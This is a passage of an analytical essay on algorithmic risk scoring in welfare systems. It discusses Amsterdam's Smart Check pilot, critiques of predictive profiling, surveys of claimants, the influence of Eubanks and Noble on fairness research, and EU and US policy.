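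| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse by every measure except the last, since the model was more likely to be wrong when it flagged a Dutch applicant. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in this data were worth investigating, so some conflict between the measures was inevitable.

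Officials decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group. They argued that this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, whereas the share of flags that were wrong mainly measured efficiency. This was sensible for a system whose main harm is needless investigation.

To achieve this, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. For non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to cases in which the applicant had made a serious error and more weight to the rest. They did the reverse for Western applicants. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups.

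The correction substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. It also widened the gap between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model with equal results for migrants as a whole could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Testing every such combination soon becomes impossible because the groups get too small to measure.

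### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for. Smart Check led to more investigations, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been.

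The city's evaluation was more favourable. According to the project's page on openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. If they did not, nobody could directly compare their decisions with the model's.

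Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to the cut-off of 0.56, which was probably too low. The city had trained the model on a set of cases, more than half of which were worth investigating, then used it on ordinary applicants, few of whom were. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but that would not have explained why the bias had reversed.

Chance may be part of the explanation. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 61 of 800 women and 50 of 800 men, a difference of 22 percent. If it were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex, a gap at least that large would appear more than a quarter of the time. The same percentage gap would be less likely to arise by chance if more people had been wrongly flagged. A pilot of this size could reveal a very biased model, but it could not show that a model was fair.

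De Koning and others wanted another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

Amsterdam then returned to using caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Van der Vliet said her council had always considered the old process discriminatory.

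Smart Check shows that a model with equal results on past applications can have unequal results on new ones, which a city would miss if it tested the score only before launch. It is one experiment with flawed training data, so it does not prove that every welfare score will fail.

### The case for a ban

In *Automating Suspicion*, published in June 2026, Amnesty International argues that better testing cannot solve the problem. It wants governments to ban risk profiling in social security, policing and migration, even when an employee makes the final decision. Its argument draws on a survey of 133 academic publications and on human rights law, which forbids states to treat people differently on grounds such as race or sex without a reasonable and objective justification.

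Amnesty argues first that profiling always treats such groups differently, because past discrimination has affected almost everything that governments record about people. An agency can delete nationality and postcode, but living arrangements, spending and missed medical appointments may still reveal much the same information. Second, it argues that no government has a good enough justification for this difference in treatment. Checks based on a score may find more errors than random checks, but that does not prove the score reduces fraud, and a person's resemblance to past offenders is not evidence that she has done anything wrong.

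Amnesty also rejects human review as a safeguard because the score has already singled the person out by the time an official examines the case. This is convincing, because even an applicant whom investigators clear has had to hand over her bank statements or let a stranger look round her home.

It is less convincing when it says that a simple correlation is no meaningful guide to how likely someone is to break a rule. In the random sample behind the French score, large, long-lasting overpayments were far more common among households that received substantial in-work benefit than among well-paid ones. This pattern helps locate errors, even though it cannot show that a particular family made one. The harder question, which the statistics do not settle, is whether it is right to use the pattern if poor families then face most of the inspections.

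*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a narrower argument, against systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. Indiana's system is not one of these because it applied rules that people had written. The paper examines eight systems, including Allegheny County's, for seven flaws.

Four of the flaws also appeared in Amsterdam. The model learned from past investigators' judgments, which were a questionable proxy. Its training data did not resemble the people it later scored. Its predictions were not very accurate, and its errors fell unequally on different groups. Smart Check is also strictly outside the definition, because it looked for errors already in an application, but the same criticisms apply.

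The other three flaws concern what happens after a prediction. People may change their behaviour to get a better score, which makes the score less accurate. Explaining each decision and reviewing appeals properly takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save. And officials may not know how best to respond even when a prediction is correct. Courts use scores to predict which defendants will miss a hearing, for example, but a reminder makes people more likely to turn up. A welfare office that can predict who will make a mistake on a form might likewise do more good by rewriting the form.

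Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate until their developers show otherwise, and offer 27 questions for them to answer. Critics now usually have to prove the harm, and lawyers and journalists in the Netherlands spent years trying to get the documents they needed to do so. An agency already has the data, so it is reasonable to make it prove that its system is legitimate.

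The stronger claim in "Against Predictive Optimization", that redesigning a system cannot easily remove its flaws, is harder to accept. The evidence of flaws varied between the eight systems it examined, and for one life-insurance score the evidence was only partial or circumstantial for all seven flaws. In a randomised trial in Colorado, children seemed to have fewer injuries when child-protection teams could see a risk score, which suggests that developers can sometimes meet the burden of proof.

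### Profiling under strict conditions

In the same month that Amsterdam ended its pilot, a commission set up by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit concluded that risk profiling of welfare recipients could be acceptable. The commission had considered a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to choose which existing recipients to re-examine. Leiden University's *Algoprudence* (2023) reports that the Dutch digitalisation minister received the commission's advice on 29 November 2023.

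*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets several conditions. Officials must be able to explain why they selected someone, which rules out complex methods like the one Rotterdam used. They should combine the score with random samples and profiles written by experts, so that they don't find errors only where they already look. They should also treat a re-examination as a service that helps people get their claims right, and respond to mistakes leniently. The commission would allow more kinds of profiling if an agency did this in practice, because a visit to offer help does much less harm than one prompted by suspicion of fraud.

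The commission also reviewed each of Rotterdam's variables. It would allow age, type of household, missed appointments with the city and reminders to send in documents. It rejected gender, postcode, number of children, poor literacy, ADHD and visits to a psychologist. It also rejected officials' opinions of how assertive or professional a person seemed.

This advice is more practical than a general demand for fairness, but some of the accepted variables are doubtful. Missed appointments may have an obvious connection with errors, but a claimant can miss one because she is ill, as Omega Young was in Indiana, and not because she is careless about her claim. Using missed appointments in the score can therefore put sick people under suspicion.

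Smart Check would have met many of these conditions, since its designers chose an explainable model and left out gender and postcode, but its results were still biased. A risk score therefore needs regular tests of whom it wrongly flags, as well as rules about what goes into it.

Even specialists who develop fairness methods disagree about whether governments should stop using algorithms to detect fraud. In *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview in the Dutch university magazine Cursor, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible. She finds it difficult to say whether governments should stop using them for this purpose, and suggests it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

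### Checking people at random

An agency could avoid profiling by choosing whom to check at random. Everyone would then have the same chance of being checked, and nobody could take a letter from the agency as a sign of suspicion. The agency would also learn how common errors are in each group.

However, random checks find fewer errors. In the example of the two groups, the score flagged 360 of the 2,000 claimants, and checks on them found 180 errors. If the agency checked 360 claimants at random instead, it would find about 54.

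| Method | Errors found | Error-free people checked, first group | Error-free people checked, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 180 | 6.7% | 15% |
| Random selection | 54 | 18% | 18% |

Random selection removes the gap between the groups, but error-free people in both groups become more likely to be checked, even in the second group, which the score treated worse. The agency could prevent this by checking fewer people, but it would then find even fewer errors.

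The choice depends on how good the score is and how unpleasant the checks are. In this example, half of the claimants the score flags have an error, compared with 15 percent of all claimants. If a real score is barely better than chance, an agency loses little by dropping it. If a check is one polite phone call, an extra few percent of people may not mind it, but they may mind a home visit.

An agency could also choose most cases with a score and the rest at random. The random cases would show whether the score was missing errors in groups it rarely flags. This would not satisfy Amnesty International, since the score would still single people out.

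For scarce goods such as university places, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance. This might suit subsidised housing in a city like Los Angeles, where a questionnaire could not reliably identify who was most at risk. It would not suit food stamps or Medicaid, which are not scarce in this way.

### What claimants think

Officials, researchers and campaigners usually argue about fair scores among themselves. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports a survey of 3,249 people in the United States and Britain, including some who were receiving benefits.

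In the first survey, 987 Americans read that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide a claim, and that an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5 to 30 percent more claims. Participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. But claimants rated the program 5.9 points lower than other people did.

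A survey of 1,462 people in Britain about Universal Credit found almost the same gap, 5.7 points. Participants were willing to accept a 5-percentage-point increase in wrongful rejections for each week saved. Even when the program was as fast and accurate as a public servant, they slightly preferred the public servant.

The researchers also asked some participants to answer as they thought the other group would. British participants earned a small bonus for each guess close to the other group's average. People who did not claim Universal Credit still overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 4.2 points, so they anticipated only about a quarter of the real difference. Claimants' guesses about everyone else were off by 0.9 points, an error that could be due to chance. Non-claimants who had received other benefits in the past, or who knew someone on Universal Credit, did not appear to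 guess any better.

In the American survey, claimants also misjudged non-claimants, by 4.8 points, while non-claimants misjudged claimants by 6.4 points. The evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them is therefore clearer in Britain.

A third survey, of 800 Americans, helps explain why claimants are more reluctant. Participants chose between pairs of AI programs with different speeds and error rates. Claimants cared almost as much as other people about errors, but only roughly half as much about speed. Governments often advertise faster decisions as the main benefit of automation, so this promise may appeal less to claimants than to other people.

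The right to appeal to a person did not reassure people much. Some British participants read that claimants had this right and believed it, but their preferences changed no more than chance would explain. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a summary for the public, says the information slightly increased trust, which makes the result sound more certain than it was.

These differences are only a few points on a 100-point scale, and many claimants would accept a faster program. The participants came from an online survey panel and judged imaginary programs, and the first two surveys took place in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The questions were about deciding claims, not choosing people to investigate for fraud, which claimants might like even less.

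Dong and colleagues recommend involving claimants in designing such systems, because others cannot reliably speak for them. Amsterdam involved claimants and changed the list of variables after hearing from the Participation Council. But the council mainly objected to having a score at all, and the city went ahead without its agreement.

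## How did the two books change AI fairness research and policy?

Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to having a risk score at all, but technical research on fairness before 2018 rarely considered that kind of objection. Computer scientists mostly tried to equalise some statistic between groups, such as the share of people a model selected or the share it wrongly flagged. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that almost all of this research considered only the model, its inputs and its outputs.

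One paper from 2015, for example, turned a guideline from the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law into a formula:

ratio = share of the disadvantaged group selected ÷ share of the other group selected

If an employer hires 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants, the ratio of the two hiring rates is 0.6. A ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. A programmer can apply this test to any model in seconds, but in court it is only the first step. The employer can reply that its selection method measures something the job requires, and the applicant can then point to an equally good method that would discriminate less.

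ProPublica's 2016 investigation of the COMPAS reoffending score gave researchers a shared example. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) reports that the article had about 700 citations by late 2019. Racial disparity was therefore already the field's main concern when Eubanks and Noble published their books.

Other scholars had asked broader questions much earlier. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum wrote about bias in computer systems in 1996. The law professor Danielle Citron described serious errors in Colorado's automated benefits system a decade before Eubanks wrote about Indiana's.

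### From the model to the institution

Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of a whole court or agency, not of the software it uses. Suppose a score recommends jail before trial for 20 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants. If a judge follows every recommendation to jail a Black defendant but releases half of the white defendants recommended for jail, the court jails 20 percent of Black defendants and 10 percent of white defendants. People can also reduce a disparity in a score's recommendations, as Allegheny County's screeners did.

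The paper describes four other common mistakes. Programmers may reuse a "fair" method in a setting it does not suit, or reduce fairness to a formula when people still disagree about what fairness requires. They may fail to foresee how a tool will change the behaviour of the people around it. For example, after an election, officials could use a score meant to get people out of jail to keep them there. Finally, researchers who start with a technical solution may never ask whether anyone should build the system.

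Eubanks had made similar arguments, and Selbst and colleagues cite her book twice, both times about people whom a system affects but whose needs its designers overlook. They do not cite Noble. Eubanks influenced that part of the paper, but its main idea and most of its argument come from science and technology studies, where scholars were already examining in the 1980s how machines and institutions shape each other.

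She has a larger role in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, by Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019). They accept the criticism that technical fixes can leave deeper injustices untouched, but they see four uses for computing. Researchers can use it to measure a problem, as Latanya Sweeney did with advertisements suggesting that people had arrest records. It can also make officials state their goals precisely. A law that requires social workers to act in "the best interests of the child" leaves them wide discretion, whereas the designers of a score must specify what it predicts. Researchers can also show that a proposed technical solution cannot work.

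The fourth use is to draw attention to an old problem. Eubanks's book is their main example, because she uses public interest in algorithms to tell readers about poverty. This probably helps explain why the book reached computer scientists, few of whom would otherwise read about welfare offices. The risk is that readers may conclude that better software would solve the problem.

### Harm that money cannot repair

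The information scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann made more use of Noble. In *Where fairness fails* (2019), she argues that fairness researchers repeated weaknesses of American discrimination law. Researchers looked for a faulty dataset or algorithm, much as courts looked for a guilty individual. Both also tended to consider one trait at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw had shown in 1989 how this failed Black women, who could lose a discrimination case because their employer treated Black men and white women acceptably.

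The third weakness is a focus on rights, opportunities and material resources. Hoffmann uses Noble's search results for "black girls" to show that this focus leaves out harm to people's dignity. A company can repay lost money, but an apology and a small change to a ranking do little to repair that harm. Noble's evidence is important to this part of the argument, although the legal criticism comes from Crenshaw and others who wrote long before Noble.

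Hoffmann also quotes Eubanks's article in *Harper's* on how automated tools intensify inequality unless their designers set out to dismantle it. Hoffmann uses the quotation to support an objection to equal error rates. Two people may be equally likely to face a false accusation, but the one with more money and free time can fight it more easily, as in Eubanks's own insurance dispute.

Research on language software moved in a similar direction, apparently without drawing directly on either book. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in such software. Thirty gave allocative harm as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some researchers measured stereotypes and assumed, without testing, that these would later cause people to lose out on jobs. Blodgett and colleagues urged researchers to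 treat stereotyping as a harm in itself and to say whom it hurts and why.

Noble would probably agree, but they cite neither her nor Eubanks. They took the distinction between allocative and representational harm from talks that Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others gave in 2017, before either book appeared. They also drew on linguistics and on Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019). In one of Benjamin's examples, an Apple employee working on speech recognition asked why the team was covering Australian, Singaporean and Indian English but not African American English. The boss replied that Apple's products were for "the premium market".

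In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 works and added three kinds of harm to the earlier two. Quality-of-service harm includes speech recognition that works badly for people with certain accents. Interpersonal harm includes using an app to stalk someone, and societal harm affects whole communities or institutions. Such a list can help a designer look beyond error rates, but it is less suited to Eubanks's main argument that the United States treats poor people punitively and its software continues the practice.

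### Race as more than a label

Hanna and colleagues, who all worked at Google, questioned the racial categories that researchers use to compare groups. A database usually records race as a single fixed label, but the race people enter on a form may differ from the one a stranger would assume. Researchers studying discrimination by police officers need to know what race the officers perceived, but for research on voting they may need to know how voters see themselves.

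ProPublica's COMPAS data came from Broward County, Florida, which recorded "Hispanic" as a race, unlike the US census. One of the journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people. Other researchers have found that some people's racial identification changes after they lose a job or go to jail. A measured racial gap can therefore depend partly on who recorded race and when. Researchers have reason to check their race labels as carefully as their models, though this doesn't make the large gaps in COMPAS's results meaningless.

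Hanna and colleagues also wanted more research on racist practices and less on race as a personal trait. They cited a study of 13 places that used or developed predictive policing. In nine of them, the software used data from periods when the police were under investigation for racially biased, corrupt or otherwise illegal practices. The source of the data was a reason to distrust the software before anyone compared its error rates.

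They name Noble only once, in a list of scholars who have written about race and technology, and do not cite Eubanks. Critical race theory, a body of scholarship on how law and institutions maintain racial inequality, influenced their argument much more. The citation shows that they considered Noble's book relevant, but not that it changed their approach.

### How much credit do the books deserve?

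Abeba Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), calls the books by Noble and Eubanks "seminal", along with books by Cathy O'Neil and Frank Pasquale. It also calls the work of ProPublica and of Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru landmark studies. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), O'Neil had already warned a wide audience that mathematical models could harm poor people in hiring, lending and policing.

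Buolamwini and Gebru published their study in early 2018, soon after Eubanks's book. They found that commercial software misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Abebe and colleagues note that Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements to their products. The study's influence is easier to trace than either book's because it tested named products and the companies responded to its figures.

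Eubanks gave researchers detailed accounts of welfare systems from the people who had to use them, and Noble made search results about Black women and girls a standard example of representational harm. But so many critics were making related arguments at the time that we cannot know how the field would have developed without these two books.

Citations can also exaggerate a book's influence, since a researcher may mention Eubanks in an introduction and then compare error rates as before. Birhane and colleagues looked for deeper changes by reading four years of papers from the field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), they concluded that most papers had good aims but still treated harm to marginalised groups superficially. They wanted more research based on actual uses of AI and on people's experiences, as Eubanks's was.

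Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, is also pessimistic. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that the fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. He credits it with making companies and governments more accountable, but finds few cases in which correcting a statistical disparity solved the problem. One partial success was Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women.

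Even a successful bias audit of hiring software may achieve little, because the software could treat men and women equally and still be useless. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one video-interview program, it gave a candidate a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

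Narayanan uses Eubanks's argument that welfare technology distracts from society's failure to deal with poverty. If the software is itself a bandage, he writes, then making it fair is "a bandage for a bandage". This is a much more substantial use of her book than a citation in a list. But he was still repeating her central argument seven years after the book was published, which suggests that it had not yet changed most of the field.

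Narayanan has weaker support for his claim that the movement is ineffective overall. Nobody knows how many harmful systems companies abandoned or never built because they expected criticism. He also acknowledges that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

He proposes studying whole bureaucracies instead, including what else they could do with the money. Suppose 2,000 households apply for $500 grants, half of them are in serious need, and the city has $500,000. If the city chooses households at random, it can make 1,000 grants and reach about 500 households in serious need. If it first spends $200,000 on a model, it can afford only 600 grants. Even if 80 percent of the households the model selects are in serious need, the grants will reach only 480 such households. A cheaper or more accurate model could reverse the result, but a comparison of error rates would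 leave out the model's cost. People in Allegheny County's discussion groups had similarly objected to spending money on risk models.

### The United Nations and the SyRI judgment

Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, brought many of Eubanks's concerns to an international audience. In October 2019 he reported to the General Assembly on the "digital welfare state", governments' use of digital data and technology to run and police social programmes. He warned that governments often used the technology to cut budgets, find fraud and impose conditions on claimants. He wanted them to use it to raise living standards instead, and to keep an alternative for people who could not use online services.

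Eubanks probably influenced this debate, but Alston had also seen such systems himself. In December 2017, a month before her book came out, he visited Skid Row in Los Angeles during an official trip to the United States, and he later criticised the coordinated entry system there. He may therefore have reached similar conclusions as much from seeing the same evidence as from her book.

Alston's part in the Dutch case against SyRI is well documented. SyRI was a government system that combined records on work, taxes, benefits, debts, housing and other subjects to identify people at higher risk of committing fraud. Dutch civil rights organisations, a trade union and two writers sued the government, and Alston submitted an opinion supporting them.

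On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had refused to reveal the risk model or the indicators it used, so neither the court nor the people affected could properly check how the system worked. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. The government did not appeal.

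The court also noted that officials had used SyRI only in "problem districts" and warned that the system could make biased connections based on low income or an immigrant background. This resembles Eubanks's argument that governments subject poor people to surveillance that others escape. But the judges did not find that SyRI had discriminated, and they based the ruling on privacy law. Any influence from Eubanks's book was probably indirect.

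### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers of such systems must examine their data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Before using one, a public authority must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. People significantly affected by a decision based on the system can ask for an explanation.

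These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits. Until then, claimants have to rely on older laws on privacy, equality and social security.

The Act's preamble describes people who claim benefits as typically dependent on them and in a vulnerable position, which is close to Eubanks's view. But lawmakers had European examples to draw on, especially the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, and there is no clear evidence that her book shaped this part of the law.

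Some of the worst systems described earlier would probably fall outside the Act. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, as Indiana's eligibility system and Australia's Robodebt mostly did. A score that selects people for inspection is a harder case, because an agency can argue that the inspector decides what happens to the benefit. The Act therefore addresses fairness researchers' concerns about machine learning better than it addresses the lost documents and false debts that harmed many claimants.

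Search engines such as Google are not on the Act's high-risk list. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest search engines to assess and reduce serious risks to fundamental rights, including dignity and freedom from discrimination. This is closer to what Noble asked for, though her influence is again possible rather than documented.

### The United States changes direction

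American policy seemed to be moving towards the critics' views until 2025. Two of Selbst's co-authors, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, later joined the White House science office. Venkatasubramanian helped write its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which called for protection against algorithmic discrimination and for access to a person when an automated system fails. His earlier paper with Selbst had cited Eubanks, so some influence is likely, but the blueprint was not binding.

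In October 2023 President Biden ordered the federal departments responsible for Medicaid and food stamps to address states' use of automated systems in public benefits. The departments were to promote notice to claimants, regular checks for unjust denials, appeals to human reviewers and suitable discretion for expert staff. These measures address problems very similar to those in Indiana. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

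Trump then opposed disparate-impact rules, which can prohibit a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group even if nobody intended to discriminate. The rules matter for algorithms because people may build or use one without knowing that it disadvantages anyone, as happened with the American health-care score.

In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and told the attorney general to begin repealing those based on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, including state welfare programmes. That December the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its own Title VI regulations. Individuals could not easily take over enforcement, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that they could not sue under those provisions.

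The administration argues that disparate-impact rules push employers and agencies to consider race to avoid unequal results, and so undermine equal treatment. This concern has some basis, since Amsterdam took applicants' nationality into account when it corrected its model. But the researchers who revised the Los Angeles questionnaire narrowed a racial gap without scoring people by race. A disparity can also be the first sign of a faulty proxy, which an agency may miss if it stops looking for disparities.

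Another order, in July 2025, required federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standard of ideological neutrality. It listed critical race theory, intersectionality and systemic racism as ideas that could distort AI. Hoffmann had recommended some of the same ideas to fairness researchers, as had Hanna and colleagues. In December 2025 Trump told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, and criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination by name.

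These orders left the civil rights statutes in place. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under employment law. The Title VI rules never protected people simply because they were poor. Most people in the counties where Indiana automated its benefits system were white, so most of those who lost benefits there could not have used those rules.
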